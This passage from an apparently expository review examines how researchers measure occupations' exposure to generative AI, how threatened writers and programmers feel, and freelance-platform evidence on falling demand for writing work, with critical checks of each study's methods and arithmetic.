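Pizzinelli and colleagues admit that they used their own judgment to choose the contexts, and that the protection may weaken as people trust AI more. They suggest multiplying the adjustment by a weight between 0 and 1, which researchers could lower over time. With a weight of 0.5, the copywriter's exposure would fall by 10 percent instead of 21. They also warn that a high score means protection only for workers who can use AI well.

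Researchers at the International Labour Organization instead look at how much an occupation's tasks vary in how far AI could automate them. If AI could automate most of the tasks to a similar degree, they classify the occupation as open to automation. If the average score is low but a few tasks score high, they classify it as open to augmentation. Mathematicians show the weakness of this rule. Their tasks all have the same GPT-4 label, so applying the rule to those labels would put mathematicians among the clearest cases of automation, ahead of most clerks.

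### Asking an AI rater about help and replacement

Espinal Maya (2026), in *Augmented Human Capital*, took a more direct approach by having a Claude model rate 18,796 O\*NET tasks from 0 to 100, first on how much generative AI could help a worker and then on how far it could replace the worker. The average was 48.8 for help and 39.7 for replacement. The model also classified the main way AI would contribute as decision support for 46 percent of tasks, bringing information together for 31 percent, and pure substitution for only 9 percent.

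The separate help score is close to an ordinary exposure score. In *Measuring What Cannot Be Surveyed* (2026), Espinal Maya found a correlation of 0.85 across 207 occupations between the help score and zeta, the most generous exposure score from Eloundou and colleagues. Across 11 such measures, a single factor, general relevance to AI, explained 62 percent of the variation. The difference between help and replacement explained 15 percent, so the distinction is measurable, but the scores mostly measure exposure.

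Espinal Maya also cites the help score's weak correlation with alpha (0.21 in the text, 0.17 in the abstract) as evidence that help and replacement are separate. But alpha measures exposure to a chatbot alone, not replacement, so the weak correlation is little evidence that the two are separate.

The ratings depend heavily on which model gives them and how the question is worded. Two Claude models agreed fairly well, with a correlation of 0.76, but on a smaller sample their correlations with an OpenAI model were only 0.41 and 0.31. When Espinal Maya tried four versions of the question, wording accounted for 22 percent of the variation in scores, differences between tasks accounted for 14 percent, and the rest was noise. According to the abstract, however, differences between tasks matter more than wording.

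Espinal Maya reports that Colombian workers with high help scores earn more where AI adoption is higher, at least in formal employment. This doesn't settle the matter, because the key estimate for formal workers is 0.051 in the abstract and the table but 0.164 in the text. The measure of AI adoption also contains no data on AI use. It combines formal employment, education, company size and income, so the test partly uses pay to predict pay.

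Other raters have also found it hard to separate help from replacement. In *Global Automation Atlas*, Garg, Crosta and Baier (2026) had an LLM classify nearly 18,800 tasks in 124 countries. It rated roughly 45 to 55 percent of the exposed tasks as ones where technology could either replace workers or help them, with neither clearly more common. In every country, tasks where technology could only replace workers outnumbered those where it could only help them. The classifications changed with local conditions, such as whether companies had digital records. The technology considered includes robots and ordinary software, so the figures aren't specific to generative AI.

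Rating replacement directly gives much the same result as rating exposure. Eloundou and colleagues also had GPT-4 rate how fully an LLM could automate each task, and Steele and Cruz found a correlation of about 0.94 between those ratings and the ordinary beta labels. When someone uses such a rating to call a job "at risk of automation," the rating mostly shows that the job is exposed.

### Automation and augmentation in usage data

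Records of AI use show what people chose to do, so they avoid the rater's guesswork. Anthropic sorts conversations with Claude into five patterns:

- **Validation**: the user asks Claude to check or improve something.
- **Learning**: the user asks for an explanation.
- **Iteration**: the user and Claude refine a piece of work together.
- **Feedback loop**: Claude does the task with small corrections from the user.
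- **Directive**: Claude does the task alone.

It counts the first three as augmentation and the last two as automation. Massenkoff and McCrory use the same split when they give automated tasks more weight in observed exposure.

Steele and Cruz adjusted their own exposure scores using one week of these data from August 2025, about 1.9 million conversations. For each of 17,659 tasks, they subtracted the number of automated conversations from the number of augmented ones. The surplus of augmentation was large enough for them to lower the exposure of only 223 tasks, from 70 or 80 percent to 40 percent. Those tasks were mainly teaching, counseling and scholarly writing. They make up 1.3 percent of all tasks and 9 percent of the 2,430 tasks for which anyone had used Claude. For most of the others, the two numbers were about the same, so the split didn't show whether the task was moving toward augmentation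 or automation.

Steele and Cruz's method makes clear cases look rarer than they are. It compares numbers of conversations, so a task with 5,200 augmented and 4,800 automated conversations has a surplus of 400, while a task with 20 conversations, all augmented, has a surplus of 20. Comparing percentages would pick out more of the small tasks, but percentages based on so few conversations would be unreliable. They also counted as augmentation the conversations that Anthropic couldn't classify.

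The split between automation and augmentation also depends on the product. About 40 percent of conversations in Claude's consumer version were automation, compared with 70 percent of requests through the interface that businesses use to build Claude into their own software. A company that connects Claude to its customer database has usually already decided to automate something. The same translation task may therefore count as augmentation when a freelancer does it in a chat window and as automation when a company that used to hire her does it in bulk through its own software.

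Steele and Cruz found that occupations with a lot of augmented use paid up to $7,000 a year more than those with similarly heavy automated use. The pay data are from 2022, so AI can't have caused the difference. The usage records also don't separate work from personal use. Better-paid work may simply have been harder to hand over to AI at the time. Steele and Cruz note that Claude became much better at coding on its own in early 2026, after they collected their data, so people may since have handed over programming tasks they used to work through with it step by step.

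## Which workers feel threatened, and how that is measured

A common claim is that writers feel more threatened by AI than people in technical jobs, because LLMs produce text, which is what writers sell, while programmers and mathematicians have skills that help to build AI. Support for the claim comes mostly from social media and a survey of novelists. The main evidence against it is a survey of about 25,000 American workers, in which people who used AI for writing tended to be less afraid of losing their jobs than people who used it for programming.

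Part of the disagreement comes from how researchers measure perceived threat, which is how likely workers think it is that AI will cost them their job or livelihood. Few measure exactly that. Some analyze online posts, and others ask workers to choose a category or state a probability.

### Posts on Reddit and Twitter

In *AI as a threat?* (2025), Ton, a researcher at Central European University, analyzed posts from 2009 to 2024 on 72 Reddit forums, each for a different occupation, from actuaries to firefighters. Many people worried about losing their jobs, but they also increasingly described using AI at work. People in occupations that rely on mathematics and problem-solving worried less about losing their jobs. People whose work centers on teaching and selling talked more about how to use AI.

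Ton's abstract gives no result for writing, so it supports only half of the claim. Even if technical workers worry less than average, writers don't necessarily worry more, because the average includes other occupations too. Most of the period studied was before ChatGPT, when a post about AI taking jobs could have been about robots or self-driving trucks.

For its *ECHO* project, Princeton University's technology policy center, CITP, used an LLM to search 6.5 million posts and 56 million comments from 20 Reddit forums for creative workers, professionals and educators. The posts and comments dated from December 2022 to July 2024. The project collected stories of job loss and of people who had learned to use AI or changed roles. Such stories show what can happen to workers but not how often.

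Rauchfleisch, Suarez and colleagues (2025) tested the claim more directly in *Winning and losing with Artificial Intelligence*, using 3.8 million tweets about ChatGPT posted by 1.6 million people in the two months after its launch. An OpenAI model labeled each tweet's attitude as positive, neutral or negative. In a sample of 500 tweets, its labels matched a researcher's 87 percent of the time. The model could also infer an occupation from the profiles of about 31 percent of users.

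The researchers then used O\*NET's ratings of how advanced each occupation's writing, programming and mathematics must be, on a scale from 0 to 7. They estimated how each skill related to attitude and timing, holding the other two fixed. The table converts their coefficients into percentages for one extra point of skill.

| One point more of | Odds of a positive rather than a neutral tweet | Odds of a negative rather than a neutral tweet | Rate of joining the conversation |
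|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | −10% | no clear difference | −3% |
| Programming | no clear difference | no clear difference | +10% |
| Mathematics | +9% | −6% | no clear difference |

People in writing-heavy occupations were less enthusiastic about ChatGPT, but no more hostile to it. The difference in enthusiasm is modest, since a writing rating one standard deviation higher (about 0.6 points) goes with about 6 percent lower odds of a positive tweet. The estimate for negative tweets is 0.002, close to zero.

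Technical occupations also differ from one another. Rauchfleisch and colleagues summarize technical workers as both earlier and more positive, but people in programming-heavy jobs were only earlier, and people in mathematics-heavy jobs were only more positive. As with the exposure scores, the mathematics result covers many occupations that use mathematics, so it is weak evidence about mathematicians.

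The result for writing depends partly on which O\*NET rating the researchers use. When they used each skill's importance rating instead of its level rating, people in writing-heavy jobs still posted fewer positive tweets, but the link between writing and a user's average attitude was no longer statistically significant. The link for mathematics was significant in every version.

A negative tweet about ChatGPT need not be about jobs. The model was told to count any unfavorable view or concern as negative, so a complaint about wrong answers counted the same as a fear of unemployment. In December 2022, a user's account of publishing a children's book made with ChatGPT and other AI tools angered many writers, editors and art directors. They objected to the devaluation of creative work, but also on ethical and artistic grounds.

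The mix of people posting also changes over time. The conversation became more critical during the two months, but Rauchfleisch and colleagues attribute this mainly to skeptics joining later, because early users' views changed little. A rise in worried posts on a forum can also come from worried people joining.

### Surveys of novelists and programmers

The strongest evidence that writers feel threatened comes from *The Impact of Generative AI on the Novel* (Collett, 2025). Between February and May 2025, Collett surveyed 258 published British novelists, 32 literary agents and 42 other people who work in fiction publishing. Among the novelists, 51 percent said AI was likely to end up replacing their work entirely.

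In the same survey, the share of writers who feel threatened depends on what counts as a threat. The University of Cambridge's *Half of UK novelists believe AI is likely to replace their work* reports that 85 percent of the novelists expected AI to reduce their future income and 39 percent said it already had.

The perceived threat also varies by fiction genre. Of all 332 respondents, 66 percent considered romance authors "extremely threatened", compared with 61 percent for thriller writers and 60 percent for crime writers. They considered literary fiction the least at risk, which fits the earlier point that AI can't supply a book by a particular author.

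Collett reports that 67 percent of the novelists never use AI, and those who do mostly use it for tasks they consider non-creative, such as searching for information. The novelists' fear therefore probably comes less from watching AI write a novel than from competition with AI-generated books and the loss of freelance work such as copywriting.

The survey's 258 novelists are a small part of the writing profession, and 90 percent of them have traditional publishers. Novelists with strong feelings about AI may have been more willing to answer. The survey did not cover advertising copywriters or technical writers, whose clients can more easily accept AI-generated text.

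The largest regular survey of programmers is *Developer Survey 2026* (2026), run by the question-and-answer site Stack Overflow. It drew 30,903 responses from 169 countries. Of the 18,876 people who rated their job satisfaction, 33 percent were unhappy at work, 45 percent were "complacent" and 22 percent were happy. Cawley (2026), in *New study shows concerning rise in developer burnout*, also reports growing distrust among developers about how AI may affect their jobs.

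Job satisfaction is a poor measure of perceived threat, because a programmer can be unhappy about pay or workload and still feel secure. Respondents to the Stack Overflow survey are also not a random sample of programmers. Our World in Data points out that people who use the site often are more likely to see the survey. Programmers who now take their questions to an AI model may therefore be underrepresented. Stack Overflow also changed its question about AI use in 2026, from use in the "development process" to use of AI tools or agents in the person's role at work, so answers from different years may not be directly comparable.

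The surveys of novelists and programmers can't show which group is more afraid, because the two groups answered different questions.

The programmers most worried about AI may be students who don't have programming jobs yet. *Job Anxiety in Post-Secondary Computer Science Students Caused by Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports significant anxiety among students about the loss of entry-level jobs. Some thought LLMs already programmed as well as junior developers. International students were more anxious because they need work to secure permanent residence. The anxiety led students to take more AI courses or add a second major, so it can affect who becomes a programmer even before any jobs are lost.

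### Asking workers for a probability

Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues (2026), in *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears*, asked American workers in many occupations to estimate the probability, from 0 to 100 percent, that they would lose their job to generative AI within two years. They surveyed 25,146 people in six rounds from December 2024 to March 2026, including about 7,500 who used generative AI at work.

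The average answer was 20 percent. People who used AI at work averaged 25 percent and those who didn't averaged 18 percent. The two figures cover different periods because Hartley and colleagues left the question out of the first round and asked only people who used AI at work in the second through fifth. The figure for non-users therefore comes only from March 2026. People who had never heard of generative AI didn't answer the question.

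Workers' estimates vary widely around the averages. Among non-users, 53 percent put the risk below 5 percent. The group's average is 18 percent, so the other 47 percent must have averaged between 33 and 38 percent. The typical non-user therefore feels almost safe, while a large minority sees a serious risk. Some of the high answers may be guesses, since people who have no idea often say 50 percent.

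Hartley and colleagues compare the 20 percent with workers' fear of losing their job for any reason, which averaged 13 percent in a 2024 survey by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. But the New York question covers one year and theirs covers two, and a risk of 13 percent a year adds up to about 24 percent over two years (1 − 0.87² = 0.243). Fear of AI would then make up most of that total, leaving little for recessions, bankruptcies and ordinary firings. Either workers became much more worried after 2024, or people give higher estimates when a question mentions AI than when it asks about job loss in general.

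Fear averaged 21 percent among workers in more exposed occupations and 16 percent among those in less exposed ones, using the 2023 beta scores. *What is Work For?* (Jacobs, 2026) found a similar pattern in a poll of 8,234 working-age adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India. Among white-collar workers, 40 percent thought AI was at least somewhat likely to replace their job within ten years, compared with 29 percent among manual and service workers. But writers, programmers and mathematicians are all white-collar workers with high exposure scores, so neither result shows whether one group feels more threatened than the others.

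Fear also rose with AI use. Among people in the same broad occupational group and of similar age, sex, race and education, using AI for ten more hours a week was associated with fear 3.2 percentage points higher. Hartley and colleagues suggest that people may learn what AI can do by using it. The pattern could also arise if employers planning cuts push their staff to use AI more.

#### Fear and the kind of work people give to AI

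Hartley and colleagues split AI users into those with above-median and below-median fear, then compared what each group said they use AI for at work, chosen from a list of 35 options. The result contradicts the claim about writers.

| Used AI for | High-fear users | Low-fear users |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | 33.9% | 48.5% |
| Learning strategies | 17.3% | 21.3% |
| Critical thinking | 22.6% | 23.9% |
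| Programming | 16.9% | 12.8% |
| Mathematics | 14.3% | 10.1% |
| Speaking | 13.4% | 8.7% |
| Technology design | 18.9% | 12.9% |
| Equipment maintenance | 9.6% | 5.2% |

If the two groups are about the same size, these figures also give the share of each kind of user who are highly afraid. For writing, the share is 33.9 ÷ (33.9 + 48.5), or 41 percent, which is below the average of 50 percent. The shares for programming and mathematics are above average, at 57 and 59 percent.

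The table covers people who use AI for writing, whatever their profession. Lawyers, teachers and office managers all write, and together they far outnumber novelists. The table therefore doesn't contradict the survey of novelists, but it does contradict the broader idea that using AI for writing makes people feel more threatened than using it for technical work.

### Whether AI does the core of the job

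The results may differ because workers fear AI more when it does the core of their job. For most workers, writing is a side task. A real estate agent can have AI write the listings but still has to show the apartments. But writing is the main work of a novelist or copywriter, as coding is for a programmer. Hartley and colleagues similarly think that people who use AI to draft text see it as an aid, while people who watch it write code or design systems see it do a task central to their work.

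Their appendix gives some evidence on this by listing the occupations that most often use AI for a given task, with the average fear among workers who use AI at work. These are the seven for writing and the seven for programming.

| Most frequent users for writing | Average fear | Respondents | Most frequent users for programming | Average fear | Respondents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marketing agents | 38.4% | 14 | Research scientists | 37.1% | 25 |
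| Secretaries and administrative assistants | 27.7% | 26 | Telecommunications equipment installers | 30.8% | 10 |
| Education and childcare administrators | 27.6% | 14 | Computer and office machine repairers | 29.5% | 20 |
| Real estate agents | 17.6% | 38 | Software and web developers, programmers | 26.4% | 228 |
| Lawyers and law clerks | 10.9% | 69 | Data scientists | 14.0% | 15 |
| Librarians and media collection workers | 5.0% | 11 | Database and network administrators | 12.3% | 22 |
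| University teachers of health subjects | 4.1% | 17 | Electricians | 4.5% | 10 |

Parts of the list fit the explanation well. Marketing agents, who sell text, are far more afraid than lawyers, who write constantly but sell advice and take responsibility for it. Secretaries, for whom letters and documents are a large part of the job, fall between the two.

Other results don't fit this pattern. Data scientists spend much of their time programming but report about half as much fear as developers. Research scientists are among the most afraid, although programming is usually a means to their research. Most of the groups are also tiny. With 14 marketing agents, the average would move by seven points if one person changed their answer from 0 to 100 percent, or by more if only some of the 14 use AI.

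Software developers are the only large group, and at 26.4 percent they are barely above the 25 percent average for all AI users. By this measure, programmers who use AI at work aren't unusually afraid. The tables don't include writers or mathematicians.

The table of AI uses also raises doubts, because the largest relative gap between high-fear and low-fear users is for equipment maintenance. An LLM can't replace a worn bearing, so these workers haven't watched it do the core of their job. The wording of the options may partly explain this gap. Nearly all of them come from O\*NET's list of skills, and someone who ticks "speaking" might mean drafting a speech or talking to a voice assistant.

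Differences in how heavily people use AI could explain the same pattern. Writing is the most popular use in the table, so it may include many people who use AI only occasionally, and occasional users are less afraid. The table does not adjust for hours of use, occupation or age.

The existing data could settle much of this. For each respondent, researchers could take O\*NET's importance rating for a skill in that person's occupation and check whether the person uses AI for it. They could then estimate

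fear = a + b × use + c × importance + d × (use × importance)

along with hours of AI use. If fear depends on whether AI does the core of the job, d should be above zero. Using AI for writing should then go with more fear among people for whom writing matters a great deal, such as copywriters, than among electricians. If d is close to zero, the pattern probably has more to do with who uses AI heavily.

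### Fears compared with vacancies and layoffs

Hartley and colleagues also checked whether the feared job losses had begun. They compared 85 occupational groups before and after ChatGPT's release, using a model of the form

outcome = occupation effect + month effect + β × (exposure × after release)

The outcome is either the number of job postings or the monthly rate at which workers become unemployed or leave the workforce. β measures how much more the outcome changed in exposed occupations than in others.

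They also used each occupation's 2023 exposure score to predict AI adoption, meaning the share of its workers who use AI at work. Actual adoption would be less reliable here because companies under pressure to cut costs may be the first to adopt AI, which would make AI look responsible for cuts that were coming anyway.

After ChatGPT's release, job postings fell 2.7 percent, relative to other occupations, in those with predicted adoption ten percentage points higher. The monthly rate of moving into unemployment was 0.14 percentage points higher. Neither estimate is statistically distinguishable from zero, and the effect on leaving work altogether was even smaller. Hartley and colleagues conclude that the data rule out displacement on anything close to the scale people fear.

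The layoff data are weaker evidence than that conclusion suggests. The margin of error allows for an increase of up to about 0.37 percentage points in the monthly rate, a third of its usual 1.1 percent. Over two years, that would add almost nine moves into unemployment per 100 workers, compared with about three at the central estimate. The data are consistent with no effect, but also with one that workers would notice.

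Hartley and colleagues found a different result in one specification, which replaced the 2023 scores with Anthropic's observed exposure. A ten-point increase in predicted adoption was then associated with 11 percent fewer job postings, which was statistically significant at the 1 percent level. The estimate for layoffs remained insignificant. The researchers are reluctant to rely on the job postings result because observed exposure, like actual adoption, may be highest where companies were already cutting back.

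The dates support their caution because the postings data end in February 2025, before Anthropic measured Claude use in August and November 2025. Companies could have reduced hiring first and turned to AI afterward. Estimates based on usage records can also vary greatly depending on which product the records come from, as Yin and Ogut showed.

It is too early to say that the workers were wrong. They were first asked in early 2025 about the next two years, so none of their forecasts has reached its deadline. The job data end in 2025, before the latest models came out. Hartley and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether workers foresee real losses or are misreading their experience with AI. Either way, the fear can do damage, since earlier studies found that people change their spending when they expect to lose their job.

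### What each instrument can show

| Instrument | Who answers or posts | What counts as a threat |
|---|---|---|
| Occupational forums (Ton) | People who post on Reddit | Worry about AI in posts |
| Tweets (Rauchfleisch and colleagues) | Users whose profile suggests a job | Any unfavorable view of ChatGPT |
| Survey of one profession (Collett) | Published British novelists | AI likely to replace their work entirely |
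| Poll with fixed answers (Jacobs) | Workers in four countries | Replacement at least somewhat likely within ten years |
| Stated probability (Hartley and colleagues) | American workers who know of generative AI | Chance of losing the job within two years |

Online posts are spontaneous and go back years, so researchers can see what people thought before ChatGPT. But people don't usually post to say they feel safe, and they post for many reasons besides fear. A poll at least includes people who rarely think about AI.

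Fixed survey answers are easy to understand, but one person may call a 20 percent risk of job loss "somewhat likely" and another may call it "unlikely". Asking workers for a probability avoids this problem and lets researchers compare their fears with later job losses, but many people can't estimate their risk that precisely.

Survey answers also depend on the time limit in the question. Jacobs found that 37 percent of workers considered replacement at least somewhat likely within ten years, while the average American estimate was a 20 percent chance within two years. If every worker expected a 20 percent risk in each two-year period, the chance over ten years would be 67 percent (1 − 0.8⁵), and most people in the ten-year poll should have considered replacement likely. The answers are easier to reconcile if a large group sees almost no risk and a minority considers replacement very likely,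 as the distribution of probabilities suggests.

People may also answer differently about themselves and about society. In Britain and the United States, Jacobs found that workers expected AI to be worse for society than for their own jobs. In Denmark and especially India, it was the other way around. A survey that asks writers about the future of writing and programmers about their own jobs could therefore find a difference between the two groups that comes only from the wording.

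Questions about job loss probably understate the threat to writers, because most writers are self-employed. A hypothetical novelist who earns £7,000 a year from books and £15,000 from copywriting would lose 68 percent of her income if AI took all the copywriting, but she could truthfully say that she still worked as a novelist and hadn't lost her job. A question about income would record the loss, and 39 percent of British novelists said AI had already reduced theirs. A salaried programmer is more likely to keep the whole income or lose it all, so a question about job loss measures a programmer's risk better than a writer's.

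The risk a worker reports doesn't measure how much they would lose. Jacobs asked workers what guaranteed income, from 60 to 120 percent of their current salary, would persuade them to quit. One in five refused every offer. People who valued their work mainly for its purpose, learning or contribution to society wanted more than people who valued it mainly for pay. Two workers who report a 20 percent risk may therefore face very different losses. The novelists' objections also went beyond money, since 97 percent were "extremely negative" about AI writing whole novels.

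Fear may also change how much people value their jobs, or at least how much money they say they would accept to leave. Workers who thought AI was more likely to replace them asked for less. Jacobs cautions that the cause is unclear, because pessimistic people might both expect to lose their jobs and settle for less.

Small professions need their own surveys. Writers and authors hold roughly one in 1,200 American jobs, so a random sample of 25,000 workers would include about 21 of them, perhaps seven of whom use AI at work. It would include, on average, fewer than one mathematician. To compare the three professions, researchers would have to recruit a few hundred people from each and ask them all the same questions about jobs and income.

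## Writers: productivity, demand and pay

Writers all sell text, but their customers often want more than text. A furniture shop needs product descriptions good enough to sell chairs. Newspaper readers want facts that somebody has checked, and a novelist's fans want the next book by that novelist. An LLM can draft all three kinds of text, so its effect on a writer depends on what the customer wants besides the draft.

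### The work that remains after the draft

Commercial copy, such as advertisements, blog posts and product descriptions, usually involves the least work besides writing. Someone still has to find out what the client wants and check the claims, but the client can often do both. Copy for banks and drug companies is an exception, because a false claim can end in court and the company wants a person to be accountable for it.

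Translators and editors start from an existing text, so the work AI leaves them is mostly judging the result. A customer who can't read the translation can't check it, which matters a lot for a contract but little for a breakfast menu. Correcting grammar is easy to hand over to a chatbot, but deciding that a chapter should be cut or that a story isn't ready to print is harder, because clients hire editors for that judgment.

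Journalists do much of their work before they start writing, by persuading people to talk, finding documents and attending court hearings. Their publishers also have to answer for errors. Writers at websites that mostly rewrite press releases do little reporting, so they are in much the same position as copywriters. For book authors, the most valuable thing left is a name that readers already trust, which first-time authors don't have.

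Writers' own accounts of their work fit this division. For *Surveying Professional Writers on AI*, Ivanova, Fedorova and colleagues (2025) questioned 301 paid non-fiction writers in early 2025. Besides writing, editing and proofreading, their common daily tasks included research, dealing with managers and checking how well a text had performed. Seventy-three percent used chatbots. Use was highest in public relations and lowest in academic writing, probably because academics face stricter standards of accuracy. The writers complained most about unnatural language, but also about factual errors and invented references, which a reporter or scholar would have to answer for. All of them also worked for Toloka, a company that pays people to prepare data for AI, so they were probably more used to chatbots than most writers.

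### Experiments on writers and readers

In the best-known experiment on writers' productivity, the economists Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang (2023) gave 453 college-educated professionals short writing tasks typical of their jobs, such as press releases and reports, and let half of them use ChatGPT. The people with ChatGPT took 40 percent less time, and the quality of their texts rose by 18 percent. The weaker writers gained most, which narrowed the gap between good and bad writers.

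A writer who spends 40 percent less time on each text can produce about 1.7 times as many in an hour. But the tasks were short and needed no interviews or research, so the result applies much better to a press release than to an investigation. The narrower gap between writers fits the expertise argument because it means more people can write acceptable copy. The experiment used the ChatGPT of early 2023, and today's models write much better.

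Later experiments tested whether readers can tell AI writing from human writing. Brian Porter and Edouard Machery (2024) showed 1,634 people poems by famous poets and imitations by an early version of ChatGPT. The readers guessed correctly 46.6 percent of the time, slightly worse than chance. In a second experiment, readers rated the AI poems more highly than the human ones, but gave lower ratings when told that a poem was by AI. That helps well-known writers, as long as readers know who or what wrote the text.

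Expert readers are harder to please, but they sometimes prefer AI writing. Tuhin Chakrabarty, Jane Ginsburg and Paramveer Dhillon (2025) asked trained writers and AI models to imitate the styles of 50 award-winning authors in short passages. Readers then compared the passages without knowing who had written them. When the models worked only from instructions and examples, the expert readers strongly preferred the human versions. After the researchers trained ChatGPT further on an author's complete works, the experts preferred the AI versions for both style and quality. AI detectors flagged 97 percent of the AI passages written from instructions and examples, but only 3 percent of those written after the further training. The passages were at most a few hundred words long, so the experiment doesn't show that AI can sustain a novel.

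Ivanova and colleagues surveyed professional writers, and fewer than 2 percent felt unable to recognize AI text. This is self-reported, and being able to recognize AI text wouldn't protect a writer's income if customers can't tell the difference or don't care.

Writers who use AI to work faster may also lose skills over time. Varanasi, Nov and Wiesenfeld (2026) surveyed 403 writing professionals for *Investigating Writing Professionals' Relationships with Generative AI*. Those who treated AI as a collaborator reported higher productivity and satisfaction but did less to maintain their skills. Those who saw it as a rival practiced more and were less satisfied. Writers who scored high on both attitudes reported high productivity and kept practicing. The answers are self-reported and come from a single survey, so the writers' attitudes may result from their circumstances rather than cause them.

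### What clients stopped ordering

Changes in demand show up sooner on freelance platforms than in employment statistics. Brookings' *Is generative AI a job killer?* explains that a client can stop ordering articles without dismissing anyone, while ordinary employment contracts adjust slowly and combine writing with meetings and e-mail. Three studies of these platforms use their records, rather than surveys, to compare occupations before and after ChatGPT's release.

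#### Counting freelancers' jobs

Hui, Reshef and Zhou (2024), in *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment*, followed about 79,000 freelancers on Upwork, a large freelancing platform, from January 2022 to April 2023. They compared people who offered writing, editing and proofreading with people in less affected occupations. After ChatGPT's release, the writers got 2 percent fewer jobs per month and earned 5.2 percent less on the platform, relative to the others.

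The 2 percent figure probably understates the loss. The researchers put the job counts through a formula that works like a logarithm but accepts zeros. Because most freelancers start no new job in a typical month, the result is not a true percentage. The researchers also estimated separately that a writer's chance of starting any job in a month fell by about a tenth, and that writers who did get work took 4.7 percent fewer jobs. Together, these estimates imply a fall of about 14 percent (0.90 × 0.953 = 0.86).

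Freelancers with better records or higher past earnings lost at least as much as the rest, and some estimates suggest they lost more. Hui and colleagues offer several possible reasons, including that less skilled freelancers may have been quicker to use AI and that more expensive ones didn't cut their prices much when a cheap alternative appeared. The study leaves out anyone who had closed their account by April 2023, and it doesn't show whether writers found work elsewhere.

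#### Counting job posts

Demirci, Hannane and Zhu (2024), in *Who Is AI Replacing?*, studied 1.2 million fixed-price job posts from a large unnamed platform, dated July 2021 to July 2023, and grouped them by the skills clients asked for. They compared writing, software and engineering jobs with data entry, audio and video jobs, which they considered less exposed to AI. In the eight months after ChatGPT's release, posts fell by 30 percent for writing, 21 percent for software, apps and websites, and 10 percent for engineering, relative to the comparison group. They left out translation because Google Translate had already affected it.

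The method, called difference-in-differences, subtracts the change in the comparison group from the change in each occupation. Demirci and colleagues publish the average logarithm of weekly posts per country, so readers can reproduce their results by hand. For writing, this average fell from 2.23 to 1.74, or by 0.49. In the comparison group, it fell by 0.24 for data entry and by 0.07 each for audio and video, or by about 0.13 on average. The drop for writing was therefore 0.36 larger. Since e^(−0.36) is 0.70, that means 30 percent fewer posts relative to the comparison group.

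Data entry is an awkward comparison group because AI can do much of it too, so the table repeats the calculation with different groups.

| Type of work | Fall in log posts | Compared with all three | Compared with data entry only | Compared with audio and video only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | 0.49 | −30% | −22% | −34% |
| Software, apps and websites | 0.36 | −21% | −11% | −25% |
| Engineering | 0.24 | −11% | 0% | −16% |

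Writing has the largest loss under every comparison, but the highest estimate for software is more than twice the lowest. The 21 percent figure, which could be cited as evidence that AI replaces programmers, therefore depends heavily on which comparison is used.

Some of the missing posts would also never have led to paid work, because clients hired someone for as few as a quarter of the posts. In the published version, Demirci, Hannane and Zhu (2025) add that competition for the remaining posts rose, and that these posts were more complex and better paid. The higher pay doesn't necessarily mean that writers were paid more for the same work, since the average also rises when clients stop offering the lowest-paid jobs.

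The extra competition arose because writers couldn't leave as fast as clients did. *"Generate" the Future of Work through AI* (2023), an early study of the same kind of market, found that demand fell immediately after ChatGPT's release, while the number of freelancers declined only slowly. It estimated that the value of transactions fell by 31.5 percent.

#### Sorting skills into substitutes and complements

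Teutloff, Einsiedler and colleagues (2025), in *Winners and losers of generative AI*, divided more than three million job posts from January 2021 to September 2023 into 116 groups of skills. With the help of OpenAI's GPT-4o, they labelled a group substitutable if a non-expert with an LLM could do the job. They labelled it complementary if an LLM made the work much faster but the job still needed an expert. They classed 12 groups as substitutable (mostly writing and translation), 59 as complementary (including most programming) and 45 as unaffected.

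After ChatGPT's release, job posts for unaffected skills rose by 17 percent, and posts for substitutable skills fell by 24 percent relative to them. Teutloff and colleagues subtract 24 from 17 and report that substitutable posts fell by 7 percent. The changes should be multiplied instead (1.17 × 0.76 = 0.89), which gives a fall of about 11 percent.

The results for individual groups show how much the kind of writing matters:

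| Skill group | Change in posts relative to unaffected skills |
|---|---|
| "About us" pages | −59% |
| Real estate texts | −52% |
| Translation, Western European languages | −23% |
| Blog writing | −20% |
| Machine learning | +24% |
| AI chatbot development | +179% |

The losses in substitutable work were mainly in jobs of up to three weeks, where posts fell by 25 percent. Posts for jobs longer than 18 weeks fell by an estimated 6 percent, which was not statistically significant. Demand fell by similar amounts for beginner, intermediate and experienced freelancers, much as Hui and colleagues found for top-rated freelancers.

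Complementary skills as a whole showed no clear change, because gains in some groups offset losses in others. Posts for beginners in these groups fell by about 15 percent. The study therefore did not find the large fall in software posts that Demirci and colleagues found. The platforms and comparison groups may differ, and a single category for all software would obscure growth in chatbot development because ordinary websites are much more numerous. The researchers also labeled the skills with some hindsight, since other studies had already reported losses for writers.

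#### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

The losses in writing have continued on Upwork. In *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age*, a joint report by OpenAI and Upwork researchers, Chin, Kala and colleagues (2026) found that posts for content writing fell more than twice as fast as posts overall between early 2023 and early 2025. Over the following year, content writing's share of all posts fell by almost a third, from 1.84 to 1.27 percent. Content writing made up 14.5 percent of a sample of ChatGPT conversations, which suggests that many people now draft for themselves what they used to pay others to write. In programming, web development's share of Upwork posts fell by two percentage points, while mobile development's rose by more than two.

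Clients pay more for projects that involve AI. Their fixed budgets were about 52 percent higher than for similar projects without it, but hourly rates were only 1.5 percent higher. Freelancers hired by the hour for AI-related work worked 41 percent more hours in the first 90 days, so the larger budgets mostly reflect more work. Little of that growth went to writing, since AI-generated written content lost share within AI-related posts while video production and social media campaign management gained. Chin and colleagues don't claim that AI caused these patterns, and both companies benefit from the idea that AI creates freelance work.

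Companies' spending records point the same way, though they don't separate writing from other freelance work. *Payrolls to Prompts* (Stevens, 2026) tracks companies that hired through freelance platforms in early 2022, using data from Ramp, the expense management company where Stevens works. The platforms' share of these companies' spending fell from 0.66 percent in late 2021 to 0.14 percent in the third quarter of 2025, while the share going to OpenAI and Anthropic rose from zero to 2.85 percent. Among the companies that had relied most on freelancers, AI spending rose by only three cents for each dollar that platform spending fell.

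Stevens takes this as evidence that AI replaces freelancers at a small fraction of the cost. But he chose companies because they were using freelancers in early 2022, and some would have finished their projects and stopped using freelancers anyway. The three cents also include AI the companies bought for every other purpose.

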